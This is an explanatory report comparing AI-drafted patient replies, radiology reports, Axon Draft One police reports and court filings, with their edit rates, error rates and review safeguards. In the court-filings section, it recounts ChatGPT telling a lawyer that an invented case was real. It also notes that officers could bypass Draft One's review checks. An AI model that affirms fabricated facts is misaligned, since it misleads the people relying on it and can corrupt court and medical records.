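The researchers tested six language models on up to 700 patient messages. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 26%, with a prompt listing the elements of a good reply. A small model the researchers trained on past replies scored 25%. They interpret these scores as a 25–26% reduction in clinicians' edits, assuming that an addition and a deletion take equal effort.

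This interpretation is doubtful. In the example above, writing the reply from scratch would mean adding five sentences, while using the draft requires nine changes. If additions and deletions took equal effort, the draft would increase the work even though its score is 31%. Deleting a sentence is usually easier than writing one, so the draft may well save time, but the score doesn't show how much and is better understood as a measure of overlap.

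The best scores also come from the easiest test, which used 100 partly synthetic messages that a doctor answered using a form with a box for each element of a good reply. On a test of 300 real messages and the replies clinicians had sent, the best training method averaged only 15% across the three smaller models. Privacy rules barred the commercial models from the real messages.

Even a good draft would score low on this measure. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another clinician answering the same message, it scored just 24%. The method assumes that clinicians would edit every draft until it matched what they would have written themselves. It probably overstates how much they would edit, because they may accept a different but adequate answer, as the Indian doctors mostly did.

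No clinician edited a draft in the Dartmouth study, and the hospital network didn't allow the models to answer live messages. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* still presents the results as evidence that physicians may spend more time editing than writing, but leaves measuring that time to future work. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses that a draft won't help much unless less than 30% of its content needs changing.

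### Common faults in the drafts

Many drafts give medical advice where a clinician would ask a question. Dartmouth's article describes a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The draft suggested that the drug might require changes to her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

The Dartmouth researchers found the same tendency across their three sets of messages. Questions about symptoms appeared in 2% of the drafts from models without special prompts or training and in 36% of the clinicians' replies. Explanations of a medical problem appeared in 89% of the drafts and 34% of the replies, and proposals for treatment or tests appeared in 82% of the drafts and 19% of the replies.

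But the 36% mostly reflects how clinicians answer when they have time and a form that prompts them for questions. In the replies they had actually sent to patients, they asked about symptoms only 5% of the time. Most of those replies, like the drafts, lacked questions that an ideal reply would include, so a busy clinician may see nothing to add to a draft.

*Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality* judged AI replies against standards for good communication rather than one clinician's answer. Gathering information was a weakness in 37% of replies to 139 general messages and a strength in 30%. Giving information was a weakness in 40%, sometimes because the reply didn't match what the patient needed to know.

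The other common complaint is that drafts are too long. In Groningen, replies based on drafts had a median of 54 words, compared with 34 for those clinicians started from scratch. In the Indian study, answers that started as editable drafts averaged 335 characters, nearly four times the length of answers doctors wrote from scratch. Doctors left most of those drafts unchanged and typically shortened the ones they edited. One doctor said that the proper answer to "Can I swim after surgery?" is "no", but that the model's answer is much longer and means the same thing.

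Most of these deployments used GPT-4, now an old model, and newer software should write better drafts. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (October 2026) compared Epic's drafts for 51 messages with those of two systems that a hospital managed itself. Clinicians rated the hospital's drafts as more complete and more empathetic, and thought they would need less editing. The clinicians estimated this from reading the drafts, so the study doesn't show how much they would have changed before sending them.

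## AI-drafted radiology reports in clinical use

Unlike dictation software, newer programs analyze the image and draft the findings, often before the radiologist has opened the scan. An error in such a draft can therefore be a misdiagnosis. But the radiologist can check each statement against the image and look for anything the draft omits.

### From image to draft

*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital network in Chicago, built for its own X-rays. When an X-ray is finished, a server collects the images, the most recent earlier X-ray of the same body part, and the reason for the examination. One part of the model turns the images into numbers that represent their features, and a small language model writes the report from those numbers and the clinical details.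 The developers trained the model on about 4.2 million of the network's past X-ray studies, so it learned to write what Northwestern's radiologists would probably have written.

The draft takes about three seconds to generate. Radiologists load it by choosing a template in their usual dictation software and edit it by voice, so speech recognition can still add errors. They must also attest that they interpreted the images independently.

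Radiologists can't catch every error in a draft by checking it against the image. Eun Kyoung Hong, a thoracic radiologist at Stanford, estimates in RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays* that 15–20% of generated reports contain hallucinations or unsupported statements. Hong gives the example of a reference to an earlier scan that never took place, which a radiologist can catch only by checking the patient's history. Models that receive the earlier scans should make this mistake less often. Northwestern's model takes one earlier study as input, and the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer model that also drafts from earlier scans and clinical context.

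### The Northwestern deployment

Between November 2023 and April 2024, 22 Northwestern radiologists used AI drafts to report 11,980 X-rays, 82% of them of the chest. Huang and colleagues compared these with 11,980 X-rays that the same radiologists had reported just before they started using drafts. The estimated time per report fell from 189 to 160 seconds, or 15.5%. Radiologists without drafts showed no significant change over the same period.

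The saving varied greatly between radiologists. Huang and colleagues' supplement shows that seven of the 22 were slower with drafts. Weighting each radiologist's saving by their number of X-rays gives an average of about 18 seconds per X-ray, and one radiologist accounts for about four-fifths of the total saving. The researchers report that the effect remained statistically significant whichever radiologist they left out.

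Radiologists edited the drafts heavily. The median edit rate (word-level edit distance divided by the number of words in the draft) was 31% for chest X-rays and 63% for the rest. Three-quarters of the chest drafts had an edit rate of at least 16%. Some of the edits were probably stylistic, because the hospital ran the model with one standard radiologist's name to keep the format uniform, while the radiologists had all created their own templates.

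Other edits were small but important. In one published example, the draft and the final report differ on whether fluid in the lungs "has improved" or "is unchanged". Each additional edited word was associated with about 1.2 more seconds of work, but time was not significantly associated with an automatic score of how well the draft's clinical content matched the final report's.

Eight radiologists reviewed 800 finished reports, half written with AI drafts and half without. They interpreted the images themselves first, then graded each report without knowing how it had been produced. Neither clinical accuracy nor overall writing quality differed significantly between the two groups, though chest reports scored somewhat better for writing when they had started as drafts. Radiologists later issued corrections to 17 of the reports written with drafts and 16 of the earlier reports written without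 them.

The study therefore provides no evidence that the drafts made reports worse. It doesn't give a correction rate, because the reviewers graded only the finished reports and nobody counted the errors in the drafts.

In a separate test, the drafts missed some serious findings. Huang and colleagues searched the drafts of 97,651 X-rays for unexpected collapsed lungs that needed urgent attention. Radiologists had reported 33 such cases to the patients' medical teams, and the search missed nine. In most of the nine, the radiologist had described the collapse as small or uncertain, while the draft stated that there was no significant collapse. These cases can't count as corrections because most of the network's radiologists didn't have access to the drafts.

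### Rising acceptance with repeated use

Radiologists may accept more drafts as they get used to them. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* describes a 2025 study by Hong and colleagues, in which five radiologists reviewed AI drafts for 756 chest X-rays from a public collection. During the study, the average reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds, and the share of drafts left unedited rose from 54.6% to 60.2%. That share was 68.9% for normal X-rays and 52.6% for abnormal ones.

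Better drafts probably don't explain the rise. Radiology Business and *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (Applied Radiology, 2025) both name a single model, KARA-CXR, and neither mentions an update to it.

A shift toward easier X-rays is also an unlikely explanation. If the radiologists had accepted 68.9% of normal drafts and 52.6% of abnormal ones throughout, the share of normal X-rays would have had to rise from about 12% to 47%.

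The remaining explanation is a change in the radiologists, who may have learned which of the model's usual patterns were harmless, come to trust it, or started checking less carefully. They must also have become faster at checking, editing or both. At their earlier speeds, a 5.6-point rise in acceptance could have saved 6.5 seconds per X-ray only if editing a draft took almost two minutes longer than accepting one, and the average reading time of 25.8 seconds rules that out. People speed up with practice at most tasks, so the faster reading doesn't prove that the radiologists were less careful.

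Applied Radiology interprets the higher acceptance as growing trust. Hong and colleagues write that it "did not necessarily impact the diagnostic accuracy of the final reports", which leaves open whether accuracy changed. Researchers could test this directly by planting errors in the drafts, as *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) did with three readers, and comparing how many the radiologists catch early and late in the study.

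### Acceptance rates in other studies

*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, by Sridharan, Png and colleagues, covers 1,054 chest X-rays reviewed by eight radiologists at Changi General Hospital in Singapore. The AI software looked for 10 kinds of finding. Radiologists had to accept or reject each finding it suggested, and the software put the accepted ones into a structured report. They agreed with it completely on 51.1% of the X-rays, removed at least one finding on 46.7%, and added one on 3.1%.

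Sridharan and colleagues consider the removals evidence that the radiologists were reviewing critically. That is reasonable for the X-rays where the radiologists removed something, but the removals don't show how carefully they checked the others.

The radiologists removed findings from 15 times as many X-rays as they added findings to. The software may have flagged anything suspicious and so missed very little, or the radiologists may have checked the listed findings and searched less carefully for others. The same radiologists had reported the same X-rays without AI at least four weeks earlier, so the hospital could compare the two sets of reports to see whether any findings had disappeared. The study didn't assess accuracy.

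The median reporting time fell from two minutes to 32 seconds, and to 12 seconds for normal X-rays. Part of this saving may be because the radiologists had seen the images before.

Acceptance rates also depend on the model and on what counts as acceptable. RSNA reports that when Hong compared four models, the share of acceptable drafts ranged from 28% to 67%. ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026) describes a study in which 88.4% of AI reports were acceptable by the standard criterion, similar to radiologists' own reports. But fewer AI reports than radiologist reports were acceptable without revision.

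Radiologists don't accept all of their colleagues' reports either. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, cites a large chest X-ray study in which reviewers accepted 73.3% of radiologists' reports and 70.5% of AI reports.

| Source of the figure | What counted as acceptance | AI reports accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology Business | Approved without changes | 54.6%, rising to 60.2% |
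| Study of over 1,500 drafts, cited by RSNA | Accepted without changes | 64% |
| Sridharan and colleagues | No finding removed or added | 51.1% |
| Large study in the systematic review | Accepted by reviewers | 70.5% |
| ReachMD | Acceptable by the standard criterion | 88.4% |

Judging by the 73.3% figure, careful radiologists would probably change many drafts that were as good as a colleague's report. If a department's radiologists accept 95% of drafts unchanged, either the drafts are unusually good or the radiologists are checking them less critically than these reviewers did.

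### Errors in the finished reports

Editing can make a draft worse. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists’ Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025), six residents and two medical students at University Hospital Aachen in Germany reported 35 chest X-rays in three ways: in their own words, with an empty checklist, and with a checklist that AI had filled in. The researchers measured the reports' agreement with the majority view of six experienced radiologists using kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement.

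| Method | Average time | Agreement with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Own words | 88 seconds | 0.58 |
| Empty checklist | 37 seconds | 0.60 |
| Checklist filled in by AI | 25 seconds | 0.71 |
| AI alone | | 0.81 |

The AI's suggestions improved the readers' reports, but the reports the readers edited agreed less with the experts than the AI's suggestions did. Khoobi and colleagues describe this gap as a sign that the readers engaged critically with the suggestions. It also suggests that the readers introduced more errors than they corrected, at least when judged against the experts' view. Specialists might have done better, since most of these readers were still in training and two weren't yet doctors.

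The study also tracked eye movements, and readers made fewer than half as many over the X-ray with the completed checklist as when they wrote in their own words. But most of that drop already appeared with the empty checklist, and the eye-tracking measures didn't differ significantly between the two checklists. The AI's suggestions therefore didn't clearly make readers look less, though a study of eight people could easily miss a modest effect.

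Junior radiologists also benefited from drafts in a trial with 296 patients at three Chinese hospitals. For each patient, one junior radiologist edited an AI draft and another wrote a report alone. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the edited drafts scored 4.36 for quality and the other reports 4.12. Reports took an average of 121 seconds with a draft and 148 seconds without one. A senior radiologist revised the reports before the hospital used them, so these scores don't describe the errors that patients' doctors saw.

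A much larger study comes from Aidoc, which sells radiology software. *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes a review of more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays by specialists who didn't know which reports had started as drafts from Aidoc's First Read. *AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors* (Yesil, 2026) reports that radiologists who used the drafts made significantly fewer major diagnostic errors. The study's size and blinding make it important evidence, but independent researchers should repeat it because Aidoc has a commercial interest in the result.

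Drafts are easier to get right when the software mainly copies numbers. Thomas Jefferson University Hospital in Philadelphia uses AI to draft reports on bone-density scans. AuntMinnie's *AI system cuts DEXA turnaround time, improves reports* gives the numerical accuracy as 99.9% for the drafts and 99.4% for manually written reports.

### Comparison with residents' preliminary reports

Senior radiologists have long corrected drafts by residents, the doctors training under them. Vosshenrich and colleagues found that senior radiologists at University Hospital Basel changed an average of 0.2 words in a 51-word X-ray report and 6.4 words in a 196-word CT report. The edit rate for X-rays was about 0.4%, compared with 31% for Northwestern's chest drafts.

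Most of this gap probably comes from differences in what was counted, not in the quality of the drafts. The Northwestern figure covers all the changes made to a machine's first draft. The Basel figure covers only the final proofreading, after residents had discussed the case with a senior radiologist and corrected the report, and it leaves out common words such as "the".

Reports from night and weekend shifts are a fairer comparison, because residents often write them without a senior radiologist's help. In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, senior radiologists disagreed with something in 14.5% of 993 CT and MRI reports, and 5.6% of the reports had a discrepancy that could change treatment. *The Accuracy of On-Call CT Reporting in Teleradiology Networks* found similar rates in 7,209 preliminary reports, of which 16.9% had a discrepancy and 6.0% a clinically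 important one.

These studies grade disagreements by their importance to the patient. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) used a similar approach to grade errors in AI drafts. Reviewers found critical errors in 4.6% of unedited AI reports and 3.0% of radiologists' own reports. A hospital could grade its radiologists' edits in a similar way, separating corrections that might change treatment from changes of wording.

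### Errors that reviewers also miss

Most studies of finished reports rely on other radiologists to find the errors. These reviewers can miss the same faint nodule that the software and the first radiologist missed, and the report then counts as correct. Reviewers also disagree about what they do see. At Northwestern, they were unanimous on the accuracy score for only 61% of reports.

When reviewers miss errors, a real difference between two groups is harder to detect. Suppose that drafts raise the share of reports with a missed finding from 3% to 5%. In two groups of 400 reports each, the size of those at Northwestern, 12 reports would have a missed finding without drafts and 20 would with them. If reviewers notice 60% of these, they will count about 7 in the first group and 12 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A result of "no significant difference" therefore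 can't rule out a modest increase in errors.

Grading software against the original radiologist's report also penalizes it for being right where the radiologist was wrong. In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, three thoracic radiologists graded reports on 1,434 emergency X-rays without knowing who or what had written them. They gave the most serious disagreement score to 13.9% of the radiologists' reports, 5.3% of those from a model called AIRead, and between 16.8% and 43.0% of those from four other models. In the earlier comparison, only 3.0% of radiologists' reports had critical errors, so these rates also depend on the reviewers' standards and the mix of patients.

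Later scans, operations and biopsies can reveal findings that every reader missed. But most patients with a normal X-ray never have any of these, and the Changi researchers didn't look for such confirmation because it isn't part of routine reporting.

Disagreements between the software and the radiologist can also show which cases need a second look. At Northwestern, an emergency patient went home after a preliminary reading missed a large collapsed lung. Six hours later, a senior radiologist saw it and the hospital called the patient back. The system that searched the drafts had identified the case, but it was running as a test and sent no alerts.

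## AI-drafted police reports

In an American criminal case, the police report can influence the charge, the decision to hold someone before trial, and the plea bargain. More than 95% of cases depend on plea bargaining, according to a commentary republished by The Good Men Project, so a court may never compare the report with what happened.

Draft One is the best-documented program for drafting police reports. It is made by Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to American police. Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Axon, wrote in *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* that 326 agencies were piloting Draft One. No agency or researcher appears to have published an edit rate for its drafts. For most of the product's history, nobody could have calculated one from Axon's records, because the software didn't keep the original drafts.

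### From body camera to filed report

In 2024, Oklahoma City police sergeant Matt Gilmore and a police dog spent nearly an hour searching for a group of suspects. Gilmore would normally have needed another 30 to 45 minutes to write the report, the Associated Press (2024) reported, but this time the AI tool Draft One wrote the first version from the sounds and radio chatter the body camera picked up.

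Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised in May, describes the process:

1. When the officer stops recording, the camera's audio uploads automatically and speech recognition transcribes it. The officer can request a draft about five minutes later.
2. The officer selects one or more recordings, enters the type of incident, the severity of any charge and whether there was an arrest, and chooses a length of up to about 800 words.
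3. The software suggests details that the transcript may lack. The officer can answer by typing or speaking, and can add other notes.
4. A language model writes the narrative, by default in the first person ("I did this"). The officer inserts it into the report or discards it.
5. The officer edits the text, signs a statement, and either submits the report to a supervisor or copies the narrative into another records system.

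Kulkarni and colleagues explain that the incident type and charge are deliberately not used to write the draft, so that it doesn't draw conclusions about the suspect. The 2026 guide describes more inputs. In Axon's records software, the draft includes whatever the officer has already entered elsewhere in the report. An agency can also let officers generate a draft from their notes alone, with no recording.

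### What the microphone misses

Draft One does not process video. If an officer sees a knife on a table and nobody mentions it, the draft can't include the knife unless the officer adds it. The US Justice Department's COPS Office notes that agencies therefore encourage officers to narrate events as they happen. Axon also advises them to repeat what people say and, because the software supports only English, to translate other languages aloud.

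Doctors who use ambient AI scribes narrate their examinations for the same reason. But an officer who says "he's reaching for something" is interpreting a movement, perhaps in a hurry, and the draft may present that interpretation as an observed fact.

Errors can also come from the audio. Kulkarni and colleagues note that traffic noise, radio chatter and people talking at once can lead the software to attribute one person's words to another. In a police report, that could turn an officer's suggestion into a suspect's admission. Stanley (2024), in *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, adds that speech recognition makes more mistakes with African American English. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, asks whether a draft might present "yeah", said only to show that someone is listening, as agreement or even a confession.

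Adding video would not quickly solve these problems. Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, tested four experimental systems on 27 public recordings from British police body cameras, totaling 118 minutes. The best system overall still attributed 27.7% of utterances to the wrong speaker, and the recordings didn't support 13.6% of the events it reported. The researchers chose the recordings as a stress test and included many severe incidents, so results might be better on routine footage.

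### Placeholders and other checks

Draft One writes a bracketed placeholder beginning with "INSERT" where the transcript lacks something the report needs. The officer can't submit the report while any placeholder remains. This is stricter than the dictation systems of 2016, which let doctors sign notes that still contained marks for inaudible words.

Kulkarni and colleagues say that placeholders give officers a reason to read the draft and edit other parts too. This is plausible but untested. As EFF points out, officers can simply delete a placeholder. Placeholders also mark only the gaps that the software has detected, so a fluent sentence that says the wrong person threw a punch would be unmarked. In the translation experiment with highlighted errors, there was a hint that people checked unmarked passages less carefully, and placeholders could have the same effect.

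Agencies control most of the other checks.

| Check | What it does | What the agency can change |
|---|---|---|
| Signed statement | The officer types their name to confirm that they reviewed the draft | The wording |
| Limits on use | Blocks drafts for felonies and arrests by default | Can allow both, or block other types of incident |
| Planted errors | Adds absurd sentences that the officer must remove | Optional |
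| Minimum change | Requires changes to 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words | Optional; can warn the officer without blocking the report |

According to Stanley, Axon executives said agencies were "rapidly turning off the restrictions" on felonies and arrests, and most active agencies used Draft One for every kind of incident. Axon's chief executive said of the planted errors, "most agencies are saying no, they wouldn't use it." Both statements date from 2024 or earlier, and agencies' settings may have changed since.

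The planted errors are a weak test of review. In one of Axon's examples, a spy network turns out to be a group of trained squirrels. An officer can spot that by skimming, without comparing the draft with the recording. The software also blocks the release of any draft that still contains a planted error, so officers who submit a report will have removed all of them, however carefully they read the rest.

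The minimum-change setting makes the edit rate a target. At the 10% setting, an officer with a 400-word draft must change 40 words. Axon counts moved and deleted words as changes, so the officer can meet the target by moving a 40-word paragraph. Text that replaces a placeholder also counts. But an officer who checks the draft against the video and finds only one wrong word must change 39 others before filing it. If an agency enforces this setting, none of its reports will fall below 10% by Axon's count, regardless of how carefully its officers read the drafts.

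Officers can sometimes skip the checks. They can copy up to half of a draft in short pieces before the software asks for a signature. EFF found that Axon had told a Colorado police department about a bug that let officers bypass the safeguards on at least three occasions.

The best way for an officer to catch errors in the draft is to check it against the recording, which Axon's software can display with its transcript beside the draft. But when an administrator creates a new user role, people in that role can by default use Draft One and read transcripts but can't play the video unless the agency grants that permission separately. Officers can also check the draft against their memory, but Stanley argues that new information about an event can change what a person remembers, so an officer who reads the draft before writing anything down may come to remember the draft's version.

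### What the system records

EFF's July 2025 investigation used Axon's manuals and public records from dozens of agencies. It found that Draft One saved neither its first draft nor any edited version. The logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not what the officer had changed.

Axon did not dispute this. Its senior product manager for generative AI had told a roundtable that the company deliberately didn't store the original draft, to spare police and prosecutors "more disclosure headaches". Another Axon employee argued that officers who use a word processor don't have to keep every draft either. EFF replied that a word-processed report has one author, whereas a Draft One report combines the work of an officer and a company's software. This matters for measuring review because an officer's own early draft doesn't show how well the officer checks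 text written by AI.

Some agencies couldn't count their AI-drafted reports. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list them. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida found more than 3,000 from about four months, but only because it required a disclosure in each report and could search for the words "draft one".

The 2026 guide shows that Axon has since changed several of these features.

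| | EFF, July 2025 | Axon's guide, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Not saved | Saved if the agency turns on a setting that is off by default |
| Edited versions before filing | Not saved | Not saved |
| Use across the whole agency | No list available for export | A report covers all users |
| Finding AI-drafted reports | Keyword search, if the report contains a disclosure | Usage report, plus a download of any saved drafts |

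EFF's statement that Draft One keeps no first draft is therefore out of date for American agencies that have turned the setting on. It remains true for those that haven't, and Axon doesn't offer the feature in other countries.

### Trials of writing time

Axon advertised Draft One with a testimonial from police in Fort Collins, Colorado, that it had cut report-writing time by 82%. The criminologist Ian Adams, a former police officer, expected some saving but considered that number "flimsy", according to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops’ Work?*

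Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), in *No Man's Hand*, tested the claim at the police department in Manchester, New Hampshire. They randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual. For 755 reports, they measured the time between opening the report in the records system and submitting it. The table gives their estimates, with 95% ranges calculated from the standard errors.

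| Reports included | Average without AI | Estimated effect of AI | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 755 | 111 minutes | −30 minutes | −107 to +48 |
| Without the longest 5% | 47 minutes | +3 minutes | −4 to +10 |
| Under four hours | 51 minutes | +2 minutes | −6 to +10 |
| Under one hour | 30 minutes | +0.4 minutes | −3 to +4 |

None of these effects is statistically significant. The first row is too imprecise to be much use, because some reports stayed open for a very long time, perhaps while officers did other work. Adams and colleagues planned the trial assuming that report times had a standard deviation of about 47 minutes, but it was more than 500. The other rows are consistent with a saving of a few minutes, but not with one close to 82%. A separate analysis of 6,084 reports over a year also found no significant effect.

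The trial timed the whole report, including data entry for every person and piece of property involved. Draft One didn't do the data entry, so faster writing may have made little difference to the total time. Officers also spent a significant amount of time removing irrelevant material, correcting mistakes and adding missing facts, according to a Forbes article quoted by Techdirt. Matthew Barter, a Manchester lieutenant and co-author of the study, said it was "just easier to type the report themselves". Many officers nevertheless believed the software saved time. Manchester stopped using it in 2024.

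The police in Anchorage, Alaska, reached a similar conclusion after a three-month trial of Draft One and didn't keep it. EFF reports that their deputy chief said reviewing the drafts used up time the software had saved, and that officers had to add what they had seen but not said.

In England, Hertfordshire police tried a different program, which drafts witness statements from video interviews with victims of domestic abuse. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* reports hallucinations and statements that were harder to read than officers' own. Adams, quoted by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), says the program added 18.5 minutes per incident.

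Long editing times are some evidence that officers worked on the drafts and didn't just sign them, but they don't show whether the officers found the errors.

### Trials of report quality

In Axon's own study, Kulkarni and colleagues had 24 experts compare 113 pairs of reports without knowing which were written with Draft One. On a five-point scale, the AI-assisted reports scored slightly higher for terminology (4.20 versus 3.97) and coherence (4.05 versus 3.75). Scores for completeness, neutrality and objectivity were about the same, and the experts did not score accuracy.

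In an independent experiment by Adams and other researchers, 92 police supervisors rated the accuracy and overall quality of 80 reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One. The supervisors had an average of almost 22 years' experience of approving reports, and gave 354 ratings in total. They were no better than chance at telling which reports had used AI. Their ratings of overall quality didn't differ significantly, but they rated the AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy. According to Adams, the difference in accuracy would move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th.

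This is a warning sign but not a measured error rate. The ratings reflect how accurate a report seemed to an experienced reader, and the AI-assisted group was small. The accuracy result (p = 0.038) was one of several comparisons, so it could realistically be due to chance. The researchers also point out that all six of their quality estimates favored the reports written without AI. If the estimates were independent and equally likely to favor either group, all six would agree, in either direction, only 3% of the time. But the same people rated the same reports on every quality, so the estimates aren't independent.

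The supervisors approved about 22% of the reports in each group, although they rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate and less complete. The ACLU takes the lower accuracy scores to mean that experienced managers can recognize the software's weaknesses, but the equal approval rates suggest that recognizing them wouldn't lead managers to reject many more reports. An agency that relies on a sergeant to catch errors the officer missed should find out whether the sergeant compares the report with the footage.

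### Errors that became public

In the best-known mistake, a draft report in Heber City, Utah, claimed that an officer had turned into a frog. *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background, and the software included it in the narrative. SmarterArticles' blog post *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) cites the television station FOX 13 as identifying the software as Draft One. Sergeant Rick Keel said the department learned "the importance of correcting these AI-generated reports" from the incident. Neither SmarterArticles nor Techdirt says that the sentence appeared in a filed report.

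Anyone who read the draft would have noticed the frog. SmarterArticles contrasts it with a hypothetical draft that says a suspect reached "into" their waistband when the suspect had reached "toward" it. That error could help justify a shooting, and correcting it means changing one word.

Police in Lafayette complained that Axon software got names and license plates wrong even when they were stated clearly in the footage. But they were testing Form One, a separate product that fills in forms, so their complaints may not apply to AI-drafted reports.

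Fradella and White (2026) write in *AI is writing police reports* that errors can enter reports even when officers review them. Few documented cases trace such an error to the software. The small number of cases is weak evidence that these errors are rare, because an agency that kept no draft can't show whether the software or the officer wrote a false sentence.

### Disclosure and retention laws

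California's SB 524 addresses both the missing drafts and the difficulty of finding AI-assisted reports. As EFF described the bill in July 2025, it would require police to disclose any use of AI in writing an official report and to keep the first draft for as long as they keep the final report. EFF said Draft One couldn't comply. California has since adopted a law on AI-written police reports, though its wording may differ from the version EFF described. According to Axon's guide, a new retention feature supports legislation that requires agencies to keep original drafts.

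The feature doesn't guarantee compliance with a rule like California's, because agencies have to turn it on and a second setting can delete each draft along with the footage it came from. If a law requires agencies to keep the draft as long as the report, an agency that deletes footage sooner would break the law by using this second setting. Axon advises agencies in this position to leave the setting off.

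EFF described Utah's measure, while it was still a bill, as requiring police to disclose that AI generated a report. Disclosure lets a defense lawyer ask about the software and an agency count its AI-assisted reports, as Palm Beach did, but it doesn't show what the officer changed in the draft.

Some prosecutors have set their own rules. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refuses narratives produced with AI. In September 2026, the Wayne County prosecutor in Michigan urged caution as a small but growing number of the state's departments adopted the tools (Jones, 2026, *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*). In November, prosecutors in Maricopa County, Arizona, where Axon has its headquarters, emailed police agencies about disclosing AI use (Grigg, 2026, *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*).

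### What a saved draft makes measurable

Anyone with the first draft and the filed report can calculate an edit rate. With the footage, they can also count errors. For example, the video may confirm an officer's recorded statement that a suspect was reaching toward their waistband.

| First draft | Filed report | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "into" | "toward" | The officer corrected an error |
| "into" | "into" | Retained error |
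| "toward" | "into" | The officer introduced an error |

A reviewer who has the footage but not the first draft cannot distinguish between the last two rows. The reviewer could see that the report was wrong, but not whether the officer had missed the software's mistake or made a new one.

An analyst would need to clean the texts before comparing them. Agencies can have Axon's software add a statement to the end of the narrative. The default statement has 54 words and isn't part of the saved draft, so adding it to an otherwise unchanged 400-word draft would produce an edit rate of 13.5%. Filled placeholders also count as edits, so the analyst should report them separately from changes to the software's sentences.

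Saved drafts still wouldn't always show whether an error came from the officer or the software, because Axon doesn't save the notes that officers type or speak before the software writes the draft. The log shows only whether they provided any. If an officer's note said "into", the software may have copied the officer's mistake, but the saved draft would make it look like the software's.

Police can still measure retained errors more easily than most hospitals because they already keep recordings as evidence. Checking a sample would take a manageable amount of time. In a year-long London trial cited by Mustafa and Husain, officers made 48,281 recordings totaling 12,212 hours, or about 15 minutes each. At that length, watching the footage for 200 reports with one recording each would take about 50 hours.

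## AI-assisted court filings and the errors lawyers sign

A court sees a filing only after a lawyer has signed it. The drafts stay in the law firm, usually as confidential material, so outsiders can't compare them with the filing to calculate an edit rate. Outsiders can see some of the retained errors, because judges and opposing lawyers check filings against published law, and judges describe what they find in public orders. With ambient scribes, by contrast, hospitals can log the edits, but hardly anyone has counted the errors in signed notes.

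Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports its legal arguments or that there is a serious case for changing the law. The first famous breach involving AI was *Mata v. Avianca* in June 2023, when a New York federal judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm over a brief that cited invented decisions. According to Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), one of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT about one of the cases and got the reply that it was real.

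### What the Charlotin database counts

Damien Charlotin, who teaches law and data analysis in Paris, has kept a public database called *AI Hallucination Cases* since April 2025. It lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on material invented by AI. Most entries involve fake cases, but Charlotin also records false quotations, misrepresented sources and outdated law. He leaves out allegations that no court endorsed, with a few exceptions, and doesn't try to track every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

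Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that the researcher's list had 2,334 entries by late November 2026. The fullest breakdown comes from Vaquill (2026), a legal-data company that downloaded the list on October 12, when it had 2,184 entries, 1,492 of them American. People representing themselves account for 59% of the American entries, and lawyers for 39%. Many entries record only a warning, not a punishment. Of the 587 entries involving American lawyers, 116 led to a professional sanction.

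The table combines Vaquill's count for lawyers with an earlier count in Langham's *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (2026) that covers everyone.

| Year of decision | All US entries | US entries involving a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | 4 |
| 2024 | 37 | 14 |
| 2025 | 524 | 207 |
| 2026 | 668 by July 27 | 361 by October 12 |

Lawyers make up a smaller share of the British cases. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) provisionally attributes 18% of 100 entries to lawyers and 64% to people representing themselves, with the rest mixed or unclear. His list includes suspected and disputed cases, so it isn't directly comparable with the American figures.

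The worldwide quarterly count has started to fall. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by November 23. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models.

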